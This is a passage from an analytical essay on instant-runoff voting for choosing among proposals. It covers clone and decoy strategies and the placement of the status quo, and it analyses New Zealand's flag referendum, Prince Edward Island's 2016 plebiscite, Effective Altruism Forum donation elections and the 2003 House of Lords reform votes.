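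A separate runoff does not solve the problem. In one of Elkind and colleagues' examples, eight of 17 voters rank *c* first, and the other nine rank it last and divide equally among three rivals. With one version of *c* on the ballot, *c* reaches the second round and loses by 9 to 8. With two versions, each can get four votes against three for each rival, so both reach the second round and one of them wins. IRV would still defeat *c*, because the nine opponents' ballots would end up with one rival as the other two were eliminated.

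Elkind and colleagues concede that recruiting a politician's double may be impractical. They find cloning more realistic when a group votes on a joint plan, giving the example of software agents that can easily produce minor variations of one. A sponsor of several versions may also not care which of them wins. Slinko (2013), in *Can We Win the Clone War?*, suggests first establishing which plans differ fundamentally and which are only minor variations. This sorting is less urgent under IRV, but it still shortens the ballot, and IRV's protection against clones weakens when voters rank only some of the versions.

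Under approval voting, the effect of adding a copy of a proposal depends on how voters decide which options to approve. Suppose a voter values L at 10, M at 6 and S at 0, and approves every option she values above the average. The average is 5.3, so she approves L and M. If a second version of the library is added and she also values it at 10, the average rises to 6.5 and she stops approving M. A sponsor of M could try to gain approvals by adding a plan that voters dislike. If this voter valued M at only 4, the average of the three original plans would be 4.7 and she would not approve M. Adding a fourth plan worth nothing to her would lower the average to 3.5, and she would then approve M.

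IRV is more vulnerable to a decoy that differs from the plan it is meant to defeat. Suppose the ballot offers only L and M, and M would win by 61 to 39. L's sponsor then files the sports hall proposal, hoping to draw first choices from M.

- Under plurality, the decoy works if 23 of M's 61 supporters prefer it, because M then has 38 votes to L's 39.
- Under approval voting, it works if 23 of them approve only the sports hall and everyone else approves only a favourite.
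- Under IRV, it works if 31 of them prefer it, because M then has 30 first choices and is the first to go out. L must also be able to beat the sports hall in the last round, as it does in this town by 53 to 47.

Under plurality, L's sponsor could do equally well by proposing a copy of M, if between 23 and 38 of M's supporters preferred the copy, because both versions would then have fewer votes than L. Under IRV, the copy would achieve nothing. A sponsor who wants to manipulate IRV therefore has to find a plan popular enough to outlast the compromise but not to win.

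Green-Armytage used simulations to estimate how often losing candidates have a reason to leave or enter a race. Each simulation gave 99 voters and the candidates random positions on four issues, and candidates preferred winners whose positions were close to their own. The table shows the share of contests in which at least one losing candidate could get a winner they liked better by withdrawing.

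| Candidates in the race | IRV | Plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 6.0% | 25.1% |
| 11 | 19.3% | 49.0% |
| 19 | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| 35 | 64.0% | 65.4% |

IRV has a large advantage on short lists and almost none with 35 options. This matters for proposals because lists can grow long when proposals are easy to file. This comparison did not include approval voting.

Reasons to enter were much rarer. In simulations with two candidates and 35 potential entrants, 0.4% of IRV contests and 3.0% of plurality contests had a potential entrant who could improve the result by running and losing. These figures probably understate the risk from proposals, because the simulated entrants have random positions, whereas a sponsor can design a decoy proposal to change the result.

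### When the proposers also vote

Sponsors' own votes hardly matter in a large electorate, but in a committee they can make up all the first-choice votes. Suppose the five members of a committee each file a plan and rank it first, and the other four all rank Maria's plan second. Her plan would beat any other by 4 to 1, but the first round is a tie because every plan has one first-choice vote.

Under plurality, all five plans tie and the winner is drawn by lot, so Maria's plan has a 20% chance. Under IRV, lots decide only which plan is eliminated first. Maria's plan has an 80% chance of surviving that draw, and if it does, it receives the eliminated plan's ballot, cannot be last again, and wins. Under approval voting, it is certain to win if everybody approves two plans, but has only a 20% chance if everybody approves one.

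Dutta and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in their theorem. If every voter is a candidate and likes herself best, no option can be everyone's first choice. They therefore disregard each candidate's opinion of herself and require the rule to elect anyone all the others agree on. No rule can both meet this requirement and be candidate stable when every voter is also a candidate.

They find an exception under a weaker requirement, that no candidate can gain by withdrawing when everyone else stays in. In their example, three candidates vote on each other in a series of two-way contests, and a fourth person chooses the order. No one is a dictator, and no candidate gains by withdrawing. But the exception depends on every candidate preferring her own victory to any other outcome, so it doesn't cover a sponsor who files a decoy proposal and would rather see a different one win.

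Strategic voting is also easier in small groups, because members may know each other's views from the discussion and one ballot often changes the result. Eggers and Nowacki found that voters gain little on average from strategic voting under IRV, but they used surveys of large electorates, so their finding is weak evidence about committees.

### Can a sponsor draft a compromise that survives?

Candidates already hold views when they run, but a sponsor can write a proposal to fit between two others. Whether that proposal avoids elimination under IRV depends mostly on how far apart the other two are.

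Take the earlier model, with voters spread evenly from 0 to 100, and put two rival plans at *a* and *b*. The first-choice share of a compromise at *m*, between them, is

(m + b)/2 − (a + m)/2 = (b − a)/2,

which does not depend on *m*. Redrafting the compromise only moves first choices from one rival to the other. With rivals at 30 and 70, it gets 20% wherever it stands between them, and each rival gets at least 30%. IRV eliminates it first, although at 50 it would beat either rival by 60 to 40.

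Plurality also rejects the compromise at 50. Under approval voting, if people approve the plans that are closer to them than average, each rival gets 45%. The compromise is at exactly the average distance for the 60% of voters who stand outside the two rivals, so it loses with 40% if they leave it out and wins with 100% if they approve it.

This compromise loses under IRV even if it is better drafted, but it wins if the sponsor at 70 withdraws their plan. Sponsors who negotiate a compromise should therefore replace at least one of the original plans with it, instead of adding it to the list.

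### Where will sponsors place their proposals?

If two rivals stand at equal distances from the middle of this line, a compromise at 50 survives the first round only when one rival is below 16.7 and the other is above 83.3, which are one sixth and five sixths of the way along the line. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* proves that, with evenly spread voters, the IRV winner always lies between these two points if any option on the ballot does.

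To see why, consider the stage at which only one option *x* remains inside this zone.

1. If rivals remain on both sides, they are more than two thirds of the line apart. By the formula above, *x* has more than a third of the first choices, so it cannot be last.
2. If rivals remain on only one side, *x* is closer to the middle than any of them and has a majority.

Either way *x* survives until it wins, which plurality does not guarantee. Under plurality, somebody could make any option win, except one at the very end of the line, by adding enough other options to split its rivals' votes. This is mainly theoretical with candidates, but a sponsor who can file any number of proposals could try it.

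The guarantee under IRV keeps out extreme plans, but the zone covers two thirds of the line, so the most central plan can still lose. With at most four options and opinion symmetrical about the middle, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner. With five options, it can be more extreme. For example, if the plans stand at 1, 20, 50, 80 and 100, plurality elects the one at 50 with 30% of the vote. IRV first eliminates the plans at 100 and 1, which raises those at 20 and 80 to 35% each, and then eliminates the plan at 50.

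Polarisation can reverse the effect. If more than a third of voters stand in each outer quarter of the line, and each side has an option that is extreme enough, IRV must elect an extreme one. The guarantee also requires opinion to lie along a line, whereas a plan with a cost and a location already has two dimensions. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that the guarantee disappears when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or over a box with more dimensions. The proof builds a chain of contests in which the most central position loses the first, each winner loses the next, and one of the least popular positions wins the last. Some irregular sets of preferences do keep a protected zone, and a missing guarantee does not mean that extreme plans often win.

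These theorems take the positions as fixed, but sponsors choose theirs. *Candidate Incentive Distributions* (Ogren, 2023) simulates which voters a candidate gains most from pleasing. In these simulations, candidates benefit from appealing to more people under IRV than under plurality, but they still gain far more from appealing to their own base than to opponents. In the library town, L's sponsor gains nothing by making the library more tolerable to the sports hall's supporters unless they then rank it first, because the count never reaches their lower choices.

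In *Politics Transformed?*, Buisseret and Prato (2024) work out when candidates appeal to voters more narrowly under ranked voting than under plurality. Their model has three groups of voters, each with its own candidate and none with a majority. To maximise their chance of winning, candidates choose between a broad policy that benefits everyone and a targeted one that benefits only their own group. Voters vote honestly, and they also care about how close a candidate is to them in identity or outlook and about the candidate's personal appeal, which varies at random during the campaign. The results depend on the smallest group, whose second choices decide the contest if every group supports its own candidate.

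- If the smallest group is about equally far from the other two, both larger candidates compete for its second choices. IRV then supports broad policies, in some cases where plurality would not.
- If the smallest group is close to the middle-sized group and far from the largest, the middle-sized group's candidate can count on its second choices. This candidate may offer a targeted policy under IRV but a broad one under plurality.
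- Under IRV, both larger candidates may also settle on targeted policies, because each feels less pressure to be broad when the other is narrow. This cannot happen under plurality.

The second case resembles the vote on two reforms and the status quo, with 31 first choices for R₁, 27 for R₂ and 42 for the status quo. Under plurality, R₁'s sponsor needs at least 12 of R₂'s supporters to defeat the status quo, so the sponsor has to include something for them in the plan. Under IRV, R₁ only has to stay ahead of R₂ and be preferred to the status quo by R₂'s supporters. The sponsor can therefore safely use the whole budget to please the 31 voters who rank R₁ first.

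This is an inference from a model of candidates, and some of its assumptions fit proposals better than others. The choice between broad and targeted benefits fits public budgets very well, and with proposals, voters need not worry about broken promises. There may also be loyal groups of voters, for instance in different neighbourhoods. Personal appeal matters less, though news about a plan's cost could have a similar effect. The assumption about motives fits worst, since a sponsor may care more about a good result than about whose plan wins, and would then have less reason to write a narrow plan.

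Buisseret and Prato prove that the largest group's candidate always has a stronger incentive to be broad under IRV than under plurality. This is their most favourable result for IRV, but it does not apply when the largest group supports the status quo, because the status quo cannot change its policy. New proposals could add some pressure to moderate the other proposals. Buisseret and Prato cite work by Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak in which two candidates must be more moderate under IRV than under plurality to keep a centrist from entering. The threat of entry should be more credible with proposals, because a centrist proposal is easier to file than a centrist candidacy.

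### The status quo on the ballot, first or last

An election has to fill the office, but a vote on proposals can end with no change. Wagenaar points out that a yes-or-no vote lumps together people who reject a proposal because it goes too far and those who reject it because it doesn't go far enough. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, many voters wanted more devolved powers but had no way to say so. Adding options solves this problem but raises the question of where to put the status quo.

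A town has to decide about its closed swimming pool. It can build a new one, repair the old one or leave it shut.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | New | Shut | Repair |
| 26 | Repair | New | Shut |
| 40 | Shut | Repair | New |

The first group would rather wait than waste money on repairs, and the last group prefers the cheaper plan if the town must spend anything. The town can put the status quo and both plans on a single IRV ballot, ask first whether to do anything, or choose a plan and then ask whether to adopt it. Suppose everyone votes honestly and, if asked first whether to do anything, says yes when their favourite is one of the two plans.

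| Treatment of the status quo | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On one IRV ballot | Repair goes out; new beats shut by 60 to 40 | New pool |
| Asked first | Yes by 60 to 40; repair beats new by 66 to 34 | Repair |
| Asked last | Repair beats new by 66 to 34; shut beats repair by 74 to 26 | Shut |

The three procedures give three results because the majority preferences form a cycle. Asking first does worst, since the town repairs the pool although 74 voters would rather leave it shut. Voters who foresee the second result can prevent this only if the 34 supporters of a new pool vote against any change. Plurality on one ballot would leave the pool shut, with 40 votes.

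Asking last has the advantage that a plan cannot pass unless a majority prefers it to doing nothing. A single IRV ballot does not guarantee this. Suppose the mixed centre in the library town already exists. IRV would eliminate it first and replace it with a library, although 61 of the 100 voters would rather keep the centre. In a final vote between the two, that majority would keep the centre.

But putting the status quo last also gives its supporters an easy strategic vote. Suppose the 40 who want the pool shut prefer a new pool to repairs. Honest voting now leads to a new pool under all three procedures. On one IRV ballot, no coalition can change this, because the new pool beats both alternatives head-to-head and has slightly more than a third of the first choices, which makes it a Super Condorcet Winner. If the status quo comes last, 25 of the 40 can vote for repair in the first vote.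 Repair then wins by 51 to 49, and the pool stays shut by 74 to 26 in the second vote.

This is a push-over vote without the usual danger that too many voters take part. The status quo is not in the first vote, so it loses nothing when its supporters vote for something else, and any number of them from 25 to 40 is enough. The 26 supporters of repair can stop the manoeuvre only if some of them abandon their favourite and vote for the new pool. If all 40 status quo supporters take part, at least 17 of the 26 have to do so.

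### Do ranked ballots on measures free voters from strategy?

In *Ranked choice voting makes ballot measures better*, Stettner claims on behalf of FairVote that voters can rank options honestly because their vote counts for their next choice if their favourite cannot win. The article recommends a single ranked ballot that includes the status quo.

Its best example is a 2022 vote in Seattle. The city asked voters first whether to adopt a new voting method, and then whether it should be approval voting or ranked-choice voting. The first question passed with only 52%, while ranked-choice voting won the second with 75%. According to Stettner, some influential people who preferred ranked-choice voting to the status quo urged a "no" on the first question because they strongly disliked approval voting. A single IRV ballot would have let them rank all three options in their true order. If first choices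 had split the same way as the answers to the second question, approval voting would have been eliminated first, and voters could have safely ranked the options honestly.

The general claim is still wrong. In the library town, the options are building plans, and three of the sports hall's supporters do better by ranking the mixed centre first. Stettner also writes that a runoff between the top two of three options prevents vote-splitting from changing the result. With three options, this is equivalent to IRV, and the sports hall is a spoiler under both.

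Stettner also discusses a possible referendum on Puerto Rico's future, with statehood, independence, free association and the status quo on the ballot. He warns that supporters of a middle course could split between free association and the status quo, letting statehood and independence reach a runoff. IRV can prevent this. Suppose that, out of 100 voters, 35 put statehood first, 30 independence, 18 the status quo and 17 free association. Free association is eliminated first, and if its supporters rank the status quo second, the status quo rises to 35 and reaches the last round.

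Suppose the first choices are 38, 33, 15 and 14. The status quo rises only to 29 and is eliminated before independence. If the supporters of independence prefer the status quo to statehood, and independence would lose the last round to statehood, three of them can get a better result by ranking the status quo first. The status quo then has 32 ballots to independence's 30, so independence is eliminated and the status quo beats statehood by 62 to 38. IRV combines the votes of the two middle options in both cases, but in the second case honest voting gives supporters of independence the result they like least.

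## What has happened when instant-runoff voting was used to choose among proposals?

New Zealanders have used IRV to pick a flag design, Prince Edward Islanders to pick an electoral system, and users of an online forum to divide a charity fund. In all three votes, counting only first choices would have given a different result. The published counts show which strategic votes could have worked, but not who voted strategically.

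### New Zealand's flag, 2015 and 2016

In November 2015, New Zealand held a postal vote on the question "If the New Zealand flag changes, which flag would you prefer?" The Electoral Commission's *2015 and 2016 Referendums on the New Zealand Flag Overview* explains that the winning design would then face the existing flag in a second, binding vote.

The ballot had five designs, and voters could rank as many as they liked. Two, both by Kyle Lockwood, showed the same silver fern and stars and differed only in whether one section was black or red. A third had a black-and-white fern. The other two were Koru, a black-and-white spiral, and Red Peak, a pattern of coloured triangles. The Electoral Commission's *First Referendum on the New Zealand Flag* (2015) gives the full count.

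| | First choices | From Koru | From black-and-white fern | From Red Peak | Last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood, black | 559,587 | +5,073 | +48,499 | +57,631 | 670,790 |
| Lockwood, red | 580,241 | +4,201 | +22,628 | +48,396 | 655,466 |
| Red Peak | 122,152 | +12,409 | +14,760 | out | – |
| Black-and-white fern | 78,925 | +19,670 | out | – | – |
| Koru | 52,710 | out | – | – | – |
| Exhausted | – | 11,357 | 12,708 | 43,294 | 67,359 |

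In New Zealand's flag referendum, the red version of the flag received 20,654 more first choices than the black version, but the black version won the final count with 50.58%. In *New Zealand's Flag Referendum and Theories of Voting*, Herron points out that plurality voting would have chosen the red version if people had voted the same way, though he adds that they might not have.

The two Lockwood flags were near-clones, but one of them would have won under either plurality or IRV, because each had more than 40% of the first choices and the next design had 8.8%. When the black-and-white fern was eliminated, its ballots went to the black version over the red by more than two to one. That put the black version ahead by 613,159 to 607,070, with Red Peak at 149,321, so it would have won a plurality vote among those three. Koru and the black-and-white fern were therefore together a spoiler for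 the black version under plurality, but not under IRV.

Supporters of the red version had no useful strategic vote against the black one. The black version had more than a third of the first choices, so it could not be last while three or more options remained and was certain to reach the last round however other people ranked the designs. If it faced the red version there, it would win again, because the same voters would prefer it as in the honest count. Another design could have won only by beating the black version head-to-head. For Red Peak to do so, at least 76% of the ballots that the red version held in the third count would have had to rank Red Peak above the black version. This is hard to believe because the two Lockwood flags looked so alike, but the results cannot rule it out, since the later choices on those ballots were never counted. Nor can they show whether voters treated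 the two flags as clones.

Herron also notes that the rule can violate monotonicity, but extra support could not have made the winner, the black version, lose here. For that to happen, the black version would have had to take so many votes from the red version that Red Peak overtook the red version, and by then the black version would have had a majority.

Exhausted ballots mattered more. The final margin was 15,324 votes, and 43,294 ballots were exhausted when Red Peak was eliminated. Herron calculates that the red version would have won if about 35% of those voters had ranked it next. Some of them may have had no preference between two versions of the same flag, and others may have had a preference but not recorded it. The winner finished with 48.1% of all valid ballots.

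### Could supporters of the old flag have chosen a weak opponent?

Because voters considered the status quo last, as in one version of the swimming pool vote, supporters of the old flag could safely have voted for whichever design it would beat most easily. The count cannot show whether any did.

Supporters of the existing New Zealand flag probably had little need to vote strategically in the first referendum. NBR's *It's official Lockwood design has lock on first flag referendum vote* reports an October 2015 poll in which the existing flag easily beat every alternative. Supporters who believed that poll could rank the designs honestly or skip the first vote.

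Some of them seem to have protested instead. The Electoral Commission counted 149,747 informal votes (ballots without a clear first choice), which was 9.7% of all votes received and nearly ten times the final margin. This total combines blank, deliberately spoiled and wrongly completed papers, so nobody can separate protest from error. As a rough comparison, the New Zealand Gazette's *Flag Referendum Results* (2016) records less than 0.4% informal votes at the second vote in each of the 26 electorates from Auckland Central to Maungakiekie. Choosing between two flags is easier than ranking five, but a difference this large suggests that many voters in 2015 were objecting to a ballot without the old flag.

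In March 2016 the old flag won by 1,208,702 votes to 921,876, which is 56.7% of the votes for either flag, or 56.6% with informal votes included. About 737,000 more people cast a valid vote than in the first referendum, so a much smaller group chose the challenger than later voted on it.

Before the second vote, Herron warned that even if the chosen design lost, another new design might have beaten the old flag. The October poll is evidence against that possibility, but it was a single poll taken five months before the decision. No official vote compared the old flag with the red version or with Red Peak. Herron regrets that New Zealand did not publish the first vote's preferences by district, so researchers cannot check whether districts that later voted to keep the old flag had favoured a particular challenger.

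### Prince Edward Island's electoral system, 2016

Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province, put the status quo on the same ranked ballot as the alternatives. In a plebiscite that ended on 7 November 2016, residents aged 16 and over ranked five ways of electing their legislature:

- first-past-the-post, the existing system, which is plurality voting in single-member districts
- first-past-the-post with extra seats for party leaders
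- preferential voting, which is IRV in single-member districts
- mixed-member proportional representation, which adds members from party lists so that each party's seats match its share of the vote
- dual-member proportional representation, which uses two-member districts and allocates the second seats to the same end

The count appears in Alan's *2016 Prince Edward Island Plebiscite on Democratic Renewal*.

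| | First choices | From "plus leaders" | From preferential | From dual-member | Last count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-past-the-post | 11,567 | +1,541 | +1,358 | +1,403 | 15,869 |
| Mixed-member | 10,757 | +396 | +1,627 | +6,638 | 19,418 |
| Dual-member | 7,951 | +273 | +724 | out | – |
| Preferential voting | 3,944 | +272 | out | – | – |
| First-past-the-post plus leaders | 2,821 | out | – | – | – |
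| Exhausted | – | 339 | 507 | 907 | 1,753 |

This is the clearest of the three cases of vote-splitting. The two proportional systems together had 50.5% of the first choices, but each had fewer than first-past-the-post, which would have won a plurality vote with 31.2%. Under IRV, when the dual-member system was eliminated, 74% of its ballots moved to the mixed-member system, which won with 52.4% of all valid ballots.

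Voters might have avoided the split even under plurality voting. If 811 of the dual-member system's 7,951 supporters had switched to the mixed-member system, the mixed-member system would have won by one vote. A good poll could have persuaded that many to switch. Under IRV, they did not need a poll and could rank their favourite first without any disadvantage.

### Which islanders could have gained from a strategic vote?

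Supporters of first-past-the-post could not have saved it by helping a weaker opponent reach the last round in place of the mixed-member system. When three systems remained, the mixed-member system held 12,780 of 36,194 ballots, slightly more than a third. The other two systems therefore could not both have stayed ahead of it, no matter how their supporters had divided their ballots between them.

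Voters whose ballots counted for first-past-the-post in the third count might have done better by ranking the dual-member system first as a compromise, if most of them preferred it to the mixed-member system. If 2,760 of those 14,466 voters had done so, the dual-member system would have had 11,708 ballots and first-past-the-post, with 11,706, would have been eliminated. The last round would then have been between the two proportional systems, and the dual-member system would have won if at least 9,150 of the 14,466 voters preferred it and the rest preferred the mixed-member system.

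We don't know whether that many did, because first-past-the-post stayed in until the end and the count never used its supporters' later choices. They were in the same position as the sports hall's supporters in the library town, whose second choices came too late to help a compromise. If 63% of them preferred the dual-member system to the mixed-member system, IRV eliminated an option that a majority preferred to the winner. If fewer did, the compromise would have failed but left them no worse off, since the mixed-member system won anyway.

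### The premier's objections

The day after voting closed, the province's premier said he doubted that the result was the clear expression of the public's will that a legislative committee had hoped for. MacLauchlan (2016) gave three main reasons in *Statement from Premier MacLauchlan regarding Plebiscite*. Only 36.5% of registered voters had taken part, while turnout at the island's elections usually passes 80%. First-past-the-post had led in the first three counts, and the winner's final total came to 19% of eligible voters.

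The second ground is weak. First-past-the-post led while its opponents were divided among the other options, and it lost as soon as the count compared it directly with one of them. Treating the early lead as evidence of public support means preferring the plurality result, which ranking was meant to avoid.

The first and third grounds are the same objection, since low turnout explains most of the low share of eligible voters. Low turnout is a fair concern, but it has little to do with IRV and counts at least as heavily against the status quo, whose final total was 15.5% of eligible voters. The committee had declined to set a turnout threshold beforehand, so MacLauchlan was applying a standard that voters had not known about. Still, the people who did not vote may have had different views. In April 2019 the province held a referendum on the mixed-member system alongside its general election.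 Turnout was about 76%, and voters kept first-past-the-post by 42,372 to 39,516. Opinion may have shifted in the two and a half years between the votes, so this result does not prove that the 2016 voters were unrepresentative.

A plebiscite that included the status quo still led to a second vote between two options. New Zealand's procedure had required such a vote from the start.

### Sharing a fund among three charities

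Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with money and time, hold a yearly vote on how to spend a donation fund. They rank the charities as in any IRV election, but the count stops when three remain. These three share the money in proportion to their final votes. For example, final votes of 305, 201 and 157 would give shares of 46%, 30% and 24%.

Because the money is divided among the three finalist charities in proportion to their final votes, every ballot that ranks a finalist slightly affects how the money is split. If the fund is *F* dollars and there are *V* final votes, a voter who moves her final vote from one finalist to another moves *F/V* dollars, whether or not the vote is close.

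If the organisers eliminated no charities and divided the money in proportion to first choices, each voter would direct an equal share of the fund. Honest voting would then be best for anyone who values each extra dollar to a given charity as much as the one before. That assumption is reasonable here because the funds are small compared with the charities' budgets. This method resembles drawing one ballot at random to pick the winner, except that it divides the money instead of the chance of winning.

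The cut to three charities brings the incentive back. The third-place charity receives thousands of dollars and the fourth receives nothing, so a vote is worth far more when it can decide between those two places. Suppose four charities remain, W, X, Y and Z, with 360 ballots and a fund of $36,000, so each vote in the final count directs $100. W's supporters prefer Z to Y, and two of them rank Z first.

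| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots, four left | 130 | 109 | 61 | 60 |
| Honest ballots, payout | $15,000 | $12,900 | $8,100 | $0 |
| Two switch, four left | 128 | 109 | 61 | 62 |
| Two switch, payout | $14,900 | $12,900 | $0 | $8,200 |

(The eliminated charity's ballots divide as evenly as possible among the other three.)

The switch costs their favourite, W, $100 and moves more than $8,000 from Y to Z. In an election with one winner, a compromise vote can eliminate the voter's favourite, but here W's place is safe, so its supporters risk very little. If Z is too far behind to be saved, it is eliminated and their ballots return to W at full value. They lose only if Z would have reached the top three without them, and then only $100 each.

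Let *q* be the chance that one switched vote decides between Y and Z, and *r* the chance that Z would get in anyway. If *w*, *y* and *z* are the values the voter puts on a dollar at each charity, the switch is worthwhile when, approximately,

q · 8,200 · (z − y) > r · 100 · (w − z).

For a voter who places Z midway between W and Y, *q* has to be only about one eightieth of *r*. A voter is also much more likely to be decisive among a few hundred voters than in a public election. The survey-based finding that strategic voting gains little on average under IRV therefore does not apply to this version of the rule.

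The forum also gives voters the information they need to vote strategically. In 2024 it showed a running count once 100 people had voted, and anyone could expand the list to see which charity stood just outside the top three. Voters could change their ballots as often as they liked. The rules expressly allowed strategic voting, and the organisers gave the example of switching a first choice to a charity close to the top-three cutoff. They kept the exact closing time secret to discourage last-minute changes. Visible totals can also limit the damage from a strategic vote, because W's supporters can switch back once Z is safely ahead.

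### The 2024 result and a reanalysis

According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 485 people voted and the three winners shared about $25,600. The payouts imply final vote counts of 133, 116 and 110.

| | First choices | Four left | Final votes | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 106 | 133 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 105 | 116 | $8,271 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 100 | 110 | $7,844 |
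| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | 48 or more | – | – |
| PauseAI US | 43 | – | – | – |

Plurality voting would have split votes badly among the roughly 38 charities. Among the leading contenders, the Animal Welfare Fund, the Against Malaria Foundation and PauseAI US had the most first choices. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had only 32 first choices and would have received nothing under plurality, but it finished with the largest share because so many people ranked it below their first choice.

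The ballots of 126 voters, or 26%, had no effect on the division because they ranked none of the three winners, which left 359 final votes. In New Zealand and Prince Edward Island, less than 5% of ballots were exhausted. One commenter on the results was surprised that so many people had not recorded a preference among the main contenders, and suggested that they had voted early and never updated their ballots. Each final vote directed about $71, so anyone who had a preference among the contenders lost real influence by leaving them off.

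The organisers also reported that, had eliminations continued, the Shrimp Welfare Project would have gone out next and the Animal Welfare Fund would have beaten Rethink Priorities. A commenter on *Giving season 2025 announcement* (2025) then used the published ballots to compare the charities in pairs. The Shrimp Welfare Project beat Rethink Priorities with 50.3% and the Animal Welfare Fund with 50.9%, and it also beat the charities outside the top three that the commenter listed. A complete IRV count would therefore have eliminated the Shrimp Welfare Project in third place, although it was apparently the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one in pairwise comparisons.

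With so few voters, 50.3% is a lead of two or three votes, and the percentages may depend on how the commenter treated charities that people left unranked. But sharing the money made the order matter much less. The commenter's proposal to divide the fund according to the pairwise results among the three would have given the Shrimp Welfare Project $8,636, or $792 more than it received. If the fund had gone to a single IRV winner, the project would have received nothing.

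The proposed formula also, oddly, gives Rethink Priorities more ($8,490) than the Animal Welfare Fund ($8,473), although the fund beat Rethink Priorities head-to-head. This happens because Rethink Priorities lost to the Shrimp Welfare Project by a smaller margin than the fund did. The commenter acknowledged not knowing an established way to turn head-to-head comparisons into shares.

In reply, another commenter argued that the election serves mainly to encourage discussion and gather data on the community's preferences, so some criticisms of IRV may matter less than they would in politics. This is plausible for complaints about a few hundred dollars. But strategic voting is more of a problem when the goal is to gather data, because voters who move a safe favourite down their ballots also falsify the data.

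### Can a charity gain by appearing twice?

IRV protects against clones when there is a single winner, but not when options split a fund in proportion to their votes. Suppose three charities have 130, 120 and 50 votes and share $30,000, so the first receives $13,000. If the first charity enters as two separate programmes, with 70 and 60 votes, the charity with 50 votes is eliminated. If half of its ballots move to the two programmes and half to the remaining rival, the programmes hold 155 votes between them and collect $15,500.

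The gain comes from taking two of the three places and pushing out a competitor, so a charity too small to keep both versions in the top three would gain nothing. The forum limits the opportunity by restricting the ballot to registered or sponsored organisations that have published a funding appeal, but similar organisations with overlapping supporters can benefit without planning to.

### What strategic voters did in 2025

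The next year, 314 people voted. *Donation election 2025 winners* (2025) lists payouts of $6,693.75 to the Animal Welfare Fund and $4,259.66 each to the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation. These are exactly 44%, 28% and 28% of the total, so the two equal payments may reflect rounding rather than a tie. The Against Malaria Foundation, the last charity eliminated in 2024, replaced Rethink Priorities among the winners.

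One voter wrote in the forum's *Donation Election Discussion Thread* that they still considered the Arthropoda Foundation the best charity on the list but had ranked the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Animal Welfare Fund above it "for strategic voting reasons". If the Arthropoda Foundation was certain to be eliminated, this gained the voter nothing, because the ballot would have transferred to the Shrimp Welfare Project anyway. Dellis and Kröger's laboratory participants made a similar mistake.

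Other voters used the running count in ways that did not require misreporting their preferences. One looked at the leaderboard and added two contenders to a list of lesser-known charities, which could keep the ballot from being exhausted. Another ranked only charities from the top six and planned to check again a week later. A third put small organisations first to signal support for them, knowing they could not win, and expected the ranking of the five or six real contenders to decide where the vote went.

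None of these commenters described moving a vote from a safe favourite to a charity at the boundary, the strategy that the rule rewards most. People who did this may not have wanted to say so, and the published ballots would not show it. Coordinated voting did come to light when a user reported a couple of cases of groups mobilising blocks of votes. The organisers cancelled the votes concerned and let those people vote again.

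## Would separate rounds or yes-or-no votes on each proposal do better?

Parliaments and committees usually choose among competing proposals by voting yes or no on each one in turn, or by voting in several rounds and dropping the weakest proposal after each round. They rarely use a ranked ballot. Yes-or-no votes can reject every proposal, even when a majority prefers one of them to each of the others and to no change. Separate rounds can save a compromise that IRV would eliminate, but only if enough voters foresee how the last round would go.

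### How the Commons rejected everything in 2003

On 4 February 2003, British MPs voted on how to choose the members of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber. A committee of both houses had listed seven options, from a fully appointed chamber to a fully elected one, and an MP added an eighth, abolition. MPs could support as many as they liked. All eight failed, three of them without a count. The table shows the votes for and against the main options in 2003 and in a second attempt in 2007. The 2003 figures come from the UK Government's *The House of Lords*, and most of the 2007 figures from the Australian news site Crikey.

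| Option | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully appointed | 245–323 | 196–375 |
| Half elected | lost without a count | 155–418 |
| 60% elected | 253–316 | 178–392 |
| 80% elected | 281–284 | 305–267 |
| Fully elected | 272–289 | passed by more than 110 votes |

In 2003, the 80% option would have passed if two MPs had switched from no to yes. TheyWorkForYou's *House of Lords Reform* (2003) shows that Liberal Democrats backed it by 47 to 3, Conservatives split 73 to 75, and Labour MPs opposed it by 195 to 151. The Lords stayed unchanged, although the Commons had also rejected a fully appointed chamber, the option closest to the status quo.

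McLean, Spirling and Russell (2003), in *None of the Above*, studied the voting patterns and interviewed MPs to find out why every option failed. Taylor (2012), in *Bibliography on Lords Reform*, reports that they considered six explanations, including strategic voting and simple mistakes. Many of their findings pointed to overall support for a largely or wholly elected chamber, and they suggest that some MPs voted strategically against options they could have accepted.

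### Why vote against a second choice?

In BBC News' *The maths of Lords reform* (2003), the game theorist Andrew Lilico gave the example of an MP whose first choice was a 60% elected House of Lords and whose second was 80% elected. The vote on 80% came first, so she might vote against it in the hope that 60% would pass later. In the actual vote, the 60% option lost by 63 votes.

Suppose an MP values the 60% option at 10, the 80% option at 7 and no change at 0, and expects the first option that passes to settle the matter. Let *p* be the chance that 60% passes once 80% has failed. If her vote is decisive, a yes to 80% is worth 7 and a no is worth 10*p*, so she should vote no when *p* is above 70%. Lilico thinks MPs misjudged their colleagues, and that only the 80% option had more support than no change. If the 60% vote had come first, the MP would already have known that her favourite had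 failed and could have voted honestly for 80%.

The example simplifies the 2003 procedure, because the Commons meant to continue voting even after an option passed. A vote for 80% would therefore not have ruled out 60%, but it would have given the MP's favourite a rival with majority support.

Aidt, Chadha and Sabourian (2019) explain in *Breaking the Brexit Impasse* that a vote against one option leaves all the others open, so each voter can hope to get her favourite by voting no. In the library town, supporters of the library (L) and the sports hall (S) may both reject the mixed centre (M) for this reason. If everyone votes yes only to a favourite, L loses by 39 to 61, S by 33 to 67 and M by 28 to 72. The site stays empty, although M would beat either rival head-to-head and everybody might prefer any of the three to an empty site.

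### What does the majority threshold change?

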